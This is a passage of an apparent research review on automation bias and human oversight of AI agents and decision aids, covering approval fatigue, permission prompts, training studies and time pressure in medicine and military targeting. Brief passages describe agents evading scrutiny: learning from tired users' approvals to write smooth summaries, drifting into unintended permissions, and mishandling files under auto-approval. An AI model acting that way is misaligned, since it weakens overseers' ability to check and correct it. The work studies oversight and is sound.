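An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading email, editing files and making payments, with little human involvement. It shows the user a permission request before some steps, and carries them out when the user clicks "allow".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this arrangement asks too much of the user, who must pursue her own goal while judging the accuracy, safety and consequences of each step. This often leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

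Careless approval could also make later systems harder to oversee. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards smooth summaries over ones that invite scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

Their paper collects measures from research on automation and interface design. Several concern the moment of approval:

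- Reasoning probes ask a question when the stakes are high, such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- Action gating makes the agent wait for explicit verification before a consequential step, and may offer alternatives to choose from.
- Bounded autonomy fixes in advance what the agent may do without approval.
- Batch review lets the agent finish a unit of work and then displays all the changes together.
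- Automated pre-checks verify whatever requires no judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues did not run an experiment. They mark only two of their measures as new, and both monitor how people and agents behave. The rest come from earlier work, and some of the best-known evidence is about single decisions, such as those in the meal experiment. Ghosh and colleagues' questions resemble reasoning probes, which had unclear results, as described above.

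Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a form of bounded autonomy. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another had an AI model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

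The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but gave less protection. People who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who approved every action blocked about 60% and the AI reviewer blocked 54%. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

The reason is that people picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was already at work, and then they mostly said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users had personally approved 133. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the experiment why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they felt safer because they had already set the limits. Even the people who judged every action let through about four in ten of the actions they had never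 requested.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That difference may well slow adaptation, but it doesn't rule it out.

### When the prompt becomes another click

A prompt shown on every case soon stops being informative. If Jonas's screen shows "Have you checked the payslip?" on 1,000 files and the software is wrong on 50 of them, then on the other 950 he loses nothing by clicking "yes" without looking. Psychologists use the term habituation for a fading response to a repeated signal. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people responded less to security warnings the more often they saw them, though changing the warnings' appearance slowed the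 decline.

Some people who use agents turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, because a session can otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a programmer might see only a short command to run a script, though approving it authorises everything the script does. The reports cover only mishaps, so we can't tell from them how often automatic approval goes well.

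Better wording might help with that second problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts show whether the user can undo the action. It also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since people may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. An agent that learned from those clicks to stop asking could end up with permissions that nobody meant to grant.

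### Prompting only some of the time

If prompts lose their effect with repeated use, it makes sense to save them for the cases that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. It recommends matching human checks to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing them once an agent has proved reliable. In *From Overload to Insights*, the scientists' assistant likewise had to ask for approval mainly before editing or running code, not before reading files.

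Choosing what to check by its consequences is fairly easy, because designers know in advance that deleting a computer file is riskier than opening it. But in the housing office the consequences are much the same for every file, so the software would have to choose by how much doubt there is about each one. Relaxing the checks on a reliable system also carries a risk, since people are already worse at catching errors made by software that is usually right.

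The best direct evidence for selective prompts comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' chatbot warnings, which appeared only when a separate model detected manipulation. The warnings worked even though 80% of participants never reported noticing manipulation, so a warning may change what people do without making them better at spotting the problem themselves. Briefing people beforehand on the chatbot's tactics had no significant effect. The experiment did not compare selective warnings with warnings on every message, so it cannot show how much the selection contributed.

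Timing within the task matters too. In a brain-imaging study, people ignored far fewer security warnings when the warnings were timed not to compete with what they were doing. In another study, a design that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. This suggests that Jonas should see a prompt when he is about to click, rather than while he is reading the lease.

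People may stop checking the cases without a prompt. Suppose the housing office prompts Marta on the 100 low-confidence files, and she catches all 35 errors there. If she stops checking the other 900 files, she misses all 15 errors in them. Without prompts, she missed only ten of the 50 errors across all the files, so the office makes five more wrong decisions than before. The office could also prompt her on some randomly chosen files, so that she cannot treat a missing prompt as a sign that the recommendation is correct.

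## Can training keep an operator's reasoning independent?

Prompts and explanations help Jonas only while the software displays them, but his training should still help him when nothing on the screen suggests that the recommendation is wrong.

"Training" can mean very different things, though, and the EU AI Act requires trained overseers without specifying what they should learn.

| Kind of training | What it should change in the operator | Example in the housing office |
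|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | He understands how such systems work and where they tend to fail | Jonas learns that software often misreads poor scans |
| Warnings about bias | He knows that people over-rely on machines, so he checks more | A trainer tells Jonas that reviewers often follow wrong recommendations |
| Practice with failures | He has seen the system fail and expects it to happen again | Jonas works through practice files with some wrong recommendations |
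| Work without the system | He keeps the ability to judge a case unaided | Jonas decides some files with no recommendation |

Literacy courses and warnings mainly address Jonas's trust in the software, so they do little if he skips the payslips to save time. Practice on cases where the software fails might change his habits as well as his beliefs. Working without the software maintains the skill he needs to check its recommendations.

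### Physicians who had taken a course

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, the course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the others received error-free recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to then scored the diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free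 recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

These averages cover all six cases, so the gap on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from the help the other physicians got from correct recommendations.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25. To test the course, researchers would have to assign some physicians to it and others to a waiting list, then give both groups the same flawed recommendations.

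A later trial suggests that trained physicians still benefit from seeing on-screen information about an AI's accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The light gave physicians a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, so some may simply have followed it.

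### Does knowing more about AI help?

In a survey experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Participants also answered questions about their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. Kahn and colleagues later repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point. They report that over-reliance in the original survey followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

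If so, people don't become steadily better at using AI advice as they learn more. The earlier policy brief on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues describes a similar danger, in which people who know nothing about a technology may fear and reject it, while people with a little familiarity may overestimate what it can do. A two-hour introduction could therefore move Jonas from doubt to misplaced trust, and he might need a much longer course to reach a realistic view.

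The survey is only weak evidence that a longer course would get him there. Nobody assigned the participants to learn about AI, so those who knew more about it probably differed from the others in many other ways. Few participants were well informed, either. Only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered the survey's two quiz questions about AI.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, who are training to become army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

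Each participant judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of each image was obscured.

Participants gave their own answer first. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some advice came with a note that its source had been tested extensively, and some with a note that testing was still under way. About half of the advice, chosen at random, was wrong.

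| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
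| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Overall, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public (6.5% against 11.6%). The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference, but the cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures.

The cadets also switched to wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public (3.9% versus 9.0%). Both shares look low partly because they seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

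Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice. The conclusion is doubtful because the analysis probably classes many people who were right from the start, and had no reason to switch, as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials suggests that they included cases in which the first answer already matched the advice. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of them, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis has 516.

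The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was well tested as when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. A literacy course should teach people to consider how well a system has been tested, but that habit couldn't help in this experiment because well-tested advice was wrong as often as the rest.

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the results. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and the students choose a military career, so the cadets may have differed from the public before any training. The two groups also differed in sex and field of study, and the cadets answered in 2025, whereas the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

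The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. In the same analysis, people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. That counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, but not against the idea that other parts of their training did.

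Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny bonus on their course grade. The volunteers may have been more careful than the rest.

The task was also unlike real work. Participants looked at a simple picture, no lives depended on the answer, and everyone recorded a first judgement and saw it again on screen before making a final choice. The cadets might do worse under Jonas's conditions, where he sees the recommendation before he has read anything and it is right 95% of the time. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act when the adviser had missed something.

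### Warnings compared with experience

Warnings have not worked well. Neither the "Verify" prompts in Skitka's flight simulation nor the briefing in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' chatbot test made a significant difference.

Even people who know a product well can become careless with it. The brief by Kahn and colleagues describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He became so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

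In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers could misuse a steering feature. Its remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks. Drivers received a written summary, which they could ignore, but no training. The brief recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can and can't do. An exam might help ordinary drivers, but it might not have helped McNeill, who would presumably have passed it.

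In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the Berlin researchers Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warnings with experience of failure. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

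The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had also seen such failures in training. The experiment had 23 usable participants, so these percentages probably represent eight students out of ten and two out of eleven. Because every student had been warned, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped, but the warning alone was clearly not enough.

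Three faults later, the aid overlooked another one, and this time the groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% missing it. By then, the students who had received only the warning had also experienced the aid failing. Practice with failures may therefore work largely by letting people experience their first failure of the aid in a classroom, where it harms nobody.

But the benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

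In the housing office, practice files with wrong refusals might teach Jonas to check the income figure the software gives him. They probably wouldn't teach him to look for a second payslip that the software left out, so his practice files should include omissions like that too.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested a similar aid on 88 students, again after warning all of them to cross-check it. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone received one at the end. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis, nine followed the final one, compared with two of the 44 who had.

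Seeing the aid fail once early on also had a lasting effect on how students worked. Their trust dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but it stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. Over two hours, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, while the other students looked at 92%. The more thorough checks did not take significantly longer.

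Two hours is a short time for a safeguard to last. At 40 seconds a file, Jonas gets through 180 files in that time. We can't tell from the experiment how much a morning's practice would still help him a month later.

Some of the errors would also persist with better checking habits. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings. The other five had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but four of them seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw, even though a log of their clicks would show a complete check. For these students, practice in explaining what the readings mean might help more than being told again to look at them.

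The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since a few students still followed the aid after seeing it fail. But the results don't support the stronger claim that training is useless.

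Too much practice with failures could also teach Jonas to distrust software that is usually right, for instance if half of his practice files contain wrong recommendations. The office should include plenty of correct recommendations, then count how many of those he rejects and how many errors he catches.

### Keeping the underlying skill

Scepticism won't help an operator much if she can no longer judge a case without the software. She might suspect that a recommendation is wrong, for example, but no longer remember which kinds of income count towards an income threshold.

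Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this kind of loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

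This was a comparison over time, with no group of centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

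Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that such adjustments probably did not remove all the differences between the patients. She also notes that the study included too few procedures to analyse each doctor separately and did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could significantly affect how many adenomas they found. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

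Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become used to software directing their attention rather than lost any skill. People with an average of almost 28 years' experience would be unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within months. Zhou mentions an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. A habit like that might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

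The study measured what doctors found with the software off, so it doesn't show whether they caught what the software missed when it was on. Patients usually benefit when the software is on. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep using the software, but it also needs to find out how its doctors perform when it is unavailable.

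Regular work without AI may not be enough to prevent a decline like the one among the Polish doctors, who were already doing plenty of it. In the later period, the software was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study. If AI caused the decline, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps the decline would have been worse if the software had been on every day, or perhaps unaided work helps only when someone tells the doctors what they missed.

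Aviation has long used a similar remedy. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable, because pilots who always use the autopilot may become worse at recovering the aircraft when something goes wrong. Manual flying maintains the skill of taking over, but pilots need separate practice in monitoring because even those who fly well by hand may fail to notice that the autopilot is following the wrong course.

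In the housing office, Jonas could decide some files without seeing a recommendation. If he is right 90% of the time on his own, he would get ten in every 100 of these files wrong, twice as many as the software. Some tenants would lose money so that he could practise. He would get the same practice by deciding before he sees the recommendation, and the software's answer would then alert him to many of his mistakes before they affected the tenant. The office could also give him old files whose correct outcome it knows, and show him his errors straight away.

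### Role-play for policymakers

Reviewers and radiologists can practise on hundreds of past cases. A minister deciding whether to use military force has few comparable cases to practise on, and may not see an AI recommendation until a crisis begins. Some researchers therefore propose teaching policymakers about automation bias through games and fiction.

The game Intelligence Rising casts participants as American and Chinese leaders who decide how to develop and use AI. Its designers could add a crisis in which an AI system recommends an attack based on incomplete intelligence. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has commissioned short stories about future threats, including one in which overeager commanders experiment with AI and break the rules of war.

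The main argument for these methods is that people remember stories better than lectures. That is plausible, but it isn't clear that anyone has tested whether players or readers become better at resisting a wrong recommendation. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officials to play the game or read a written briefing. Some weeks later, everyone would get a new scenario with a flawed recommendation and enough evidence to expose it. A second scenario with a sound recommendation would show whether the game had merely made players suspicious of AI.

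The Berlin experiments suggest how to design the game. A story about a commander who trusted a faulty system works much like a warning, but in a game the simulated adviser can give the players good advice for several rounds and then mislead them, so they experience the failure themselves. Afterwards, the players should find out which evidence they overlooked, because otherwise they may blame the defeat on bad luck.

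## What can be protected when there are only seconds to decide?

Prompts, explanations and first judgements all take time at the moment of decision. Jonas needs several seconds to read a reflection question, and longer to work out his own answer from the payslips. An air-defence crew may have less than ten seconds in total. A few experiments have varied the time available to see how it affects people's use of a machine's advice.

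### What a timer does to reliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked 316 online volunteers to choose medicines for fictional sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, a second-best one that treated fewer symptoms scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

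Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer, while others saw one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when time ran out, though they could keep working after that.

| | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Followed a wrong or second-best recommendation, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Recommendation shown immediately | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
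| Recommendation shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The timer made people much more likely to follow a bad recommendation if they saw it immediately. The increase was smaller among people who answered before seeing the recommendation, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. Yet the two groups had similar scores, partly because a second-best recommendation still earned half a point. Following bad recommendations would do more harm in a job where the AI's errors injure people.

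Swaroop and colleagues conclude that under time pressure, showing the recommendation immediately is the better trade-off, because people finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner with about the same score. They would solve 88 puzzles an hour at that pace instead of 65. That speed is a good reason to show recommendations immediately in an emergency department with a full waiting room, but a poor one if the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

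The timer also hurt people who had no AI, so the AI's help was worth about twice as much with the timer as without it. Anyone who wants to withhold recommendations in an emergency should therefore compare a hurried operator who has AI with a hurried operator who doesn't, not with a calm one. The size of this effect is uncertain, though, because people without AI did equally well with and without timers in an earlier experiment by the same team.

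In that experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the timers did not significantly increase over-reliance. One likely reason is that people who had worked with a timer kept up the same pace after it was removed. Reviewers may likewise keep rushing after a busy period ends, although a session of puzzles is weak evidence of how people behave at work.

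Some volunteers followed bad recommendations far more than others throughout the session. Swaroop and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles under time pressure, these volunteers scored about 70% when they answered before seeing the recommendation and 55% when they saw it immediately. For the other volunteers, answering first did little to improve accuracy and took longer. A busy department might therefore require a first answer only on hard cases, and only from staff who tend to follow wrong advice. However, this was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and the department would need to know which staff those are.

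When people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, the effect of time pressure also depends on which step has the time limit. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time for the first answer and the time for weighing the AI's suggestion, using tasks in spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer varied by task, but people followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision.

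A hurried reviewer who decides before seeing the software's recommendation may keep her own errors instead of adopting the software's. Most of the benefit of deciding first comes from a second look at the cases where she and the software disagree, so an employer who needs to save time should try to do so elsewhere.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Pathologists often estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests work only above a minimum share. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathology staff on this task with 20 images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

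Rosbach and colleagues counted how often people were on the correct side of a 25% threshold when working alone but ended up on the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of the 280 estimates in each condition, with and without the countdown. The errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but there were only 38 such cases in total, and they did not test the difference for statistical significance.

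The AI still reduced the average error across all the images, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. At the threshold, however, following the AI made 38 correct assessments wrong and corrected only 29 wrong ones.

Staff also seemed to rely on the AI more under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same data, reports that their confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5). People may therefore feel just as sure of a hurried answer, even if they rely more on the AI to reach it.

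In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) estimated that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the person's own first estimate did. The AI's influence was greater under the countdown. People with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

All these results are weaker because nobody repeated the task without AI. A person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, may well give different numbers, so some people would have crossed the 25% line anyway. The reliance score counts any change of estimate, even one away from the AI's figure, so it would usually be above zero even for someone who never looked at the AI. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could raise the score without any extra reliance. A group that worked without AI both times would have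 shown how much of the effect was real.

### More frequent, more damaging, or both?

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation.

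On a scale from −100 to 100, participants felt slightly less responsible with the AI (69 compared with 75) and with the shorter time limit (71 compared with 73). Salatino and colleagues think this supports the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. But they give no figures on how often participants followed wrong advice, and they report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked. An operator might also feel less responsible simply because she knows she had no time.

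Salatino and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that give more direct evidence. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. In Rieger and Manzey's, people given 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen luggage X-rays agreed with many wrong recommendations. But Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage experiment as evidence that people rely on a system less when time is short. Both descriptions can be true, because people can accept many wrong recommendations and still accept fewer than they would with more time.

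On this evidence, time pressure sometimes makes people over-rely on AI more often and may make the resulting errors larger, but none of these experiments clearly shows both. The best evidence that people over-rely more often comes from the alien puzzles, where they saw the recommendation immediately and had less time than they normally took. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the 30-second limit mainly made people worse at correcting the AI. Outside the laboratory, haste can also make an error more damaging because nobody has time to undo it.

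### More recommendations than minutes

A timer in a laboratory experiment puts pressure on one decision at a time, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that in routine pathology the pressure comes from the number of samples to get through.

Suppose an analyst receives 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. If she takes no breaks, she has 48 seconds for each. That would be enough for a housing file, which takes Marta 40 seconds. But if a careful review takes six minutes, the analyst can review only 80 in a shift, and reviewing all 600 would take 7.5 people. If two people had to check each recommendation independently, the work would take 15 people.

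Even 7.5 people are enough only if the recommendations arrive evenly. If 200 arrive in one hour, reviewing them within that hour takes 20 people, because each person can review ten. If the Maven Smart System produced the 5,000 targets a day it is reportedly capable of, spending six minutes on each would take 500 hours of review a day.

An employer without enough staff has to choose between checking every recommendation quickly and checking only some of them carefully. Say 30 of the 600 recommendations are wrong. If the analyst skims them all and notices one error in five, she catches six. If she reviews only 80 but notices nine in ten of their errors, the number she catches depends on how many of the 30 are in her 80.

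| What the analyst reviews | Errors among the cases she reviews | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 600, for 48 seconds each | 30 | 6 |
| 80 random cases, for six minutes each | 4 | 3.6 |
| 80 cases that the software selects as doubtful, for six minutes each | 20 | 18 |

The catch rates are illustrative, and an employer would have to measure its own. At these rates, carefully reviewing the 80 cases catches more errors than skimming everything once those cases contain seven errors, which is less than twice as many as a random selection would contain. Sorting therefore doesn't have to be very good to be worthwhile, but careful review of a random selection can catch fewer errors than skimming everything.

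The other 520 recommendations then take effect without human review, and the record should make that clear. Otherwise, the analyst's signature appears on 600 decisions when she has made only 80.

### The dispute over Lavender

How long people spend on a recommendation can be disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published a report in which six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

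The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant legal definitions.

The officers described what they did, whereas much of the military's reply concerns what its rules require. Analysts could have broken those rules, so the rules can't settle the dispute. Detailed review logs might settle how long the reviews took, but would not necessarily show what the analysts examined.

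If the officers' account is right, more time alone would not have fixed the review. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman the system marked by mistake, but a man it confused with a militant would pass even if the analyst took ten minutes.

Unlike an incoming missile, the targets would not have forced that pace on the army either. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would take about 150 analysts one month, working eight hours a day. Some of the people would have moved in the meantime, which matters to an army, but an army that cannot review so many names can also choose to act on fewer.

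### Which decisions really have to take seconds?

Whether a decision can wait is a separate question from whether anyone can undo it. Sorting cases by both questions shows where a person really has to judge within seconds.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It can wait | Granting a housing allowance: review at normal speed and check a sample afterwards | A planned strike on a building: put no time limit on the review |
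| It can't wait | Blocking a suspicious bank payment: let the software act, then review it within hours | Firing at an incoming missile: set the rules and test the system beforehand |

Only the missile case allows no time for review before or after the decision. But the categories are less clear in practice. The housing office can reverse a wrongful refusal on appeal, but by then the tenant may have lost her home. An office that sorts cases by reversibility has to consider what happens to people while they wait for the correction.

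When decisions can wait, an organisation can limit the pace of recommendations. The software could release only as many as people can review, such as 80 per analyst per shift, and queue the rest. The military objection is that the enemy may not slow down. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate autonomous weapons, accepts that the side which observes and acts faster has an advantage. The objection is strong when a ship is under attack, but much weaker for a planned strike whose timing the attacker controls.

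A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. If the software goes ahead without an answer, an overloaded operator approves everything by doing nothing. For a planned strike, the safe default is usually to hold fire, but if a ship is under missile attack, holding fire could kill the crew. The housing office might pay the allowance provisionally, because it can recover an overpayment more easily than a tenant can cope without the rent money.

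Under heavy load, the default may apply to more cases than the operator decides, so it needs as much testing as the recommendations. An opponent might also learn that unanswered requests lapse, and flood the operators with decoys.

### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets no such minimum.

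The figure comes from research on how quickly people take in a situation, including a laboratory study of automated driving. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. But a driver mainly needs to see where the other cars are, while a weapons operator has to judge whether the machine has misidentified something, perhaps using information that isn't on the screen.

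One of ARI's own examples suggests that five seconds is too short. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds, and ARI argues that nobody can process and override a recommendation in that time. It still calls five seconds a conservative minimum, and concedes that operators also need training, a good interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

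Another Patriot accident in the same war shows why time alone isn't enough. After the loss of the Tornado, the army put its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered launchers back to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. He either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure, and he would not have learned it by waiting five seconds before giving the order.

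A better argument for the proposal is that it would make weapons that wait for human approval the legal norm, so anyone who wanted to remove the human would have to justify it and get a waiver or an exclusion. This benefit doesn't depend on whether five seconds is the right number.

But the minimum could easily become the standard. A log that shows five seconds and a click would prove compliance, just as Jonas's 40 seconds do. The exclusion may also cover the Patriot, a defensive system with very little time to act. If so, the rule would not apply to the accidents ARI uses to argue for it.

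### Judging the case before it arises

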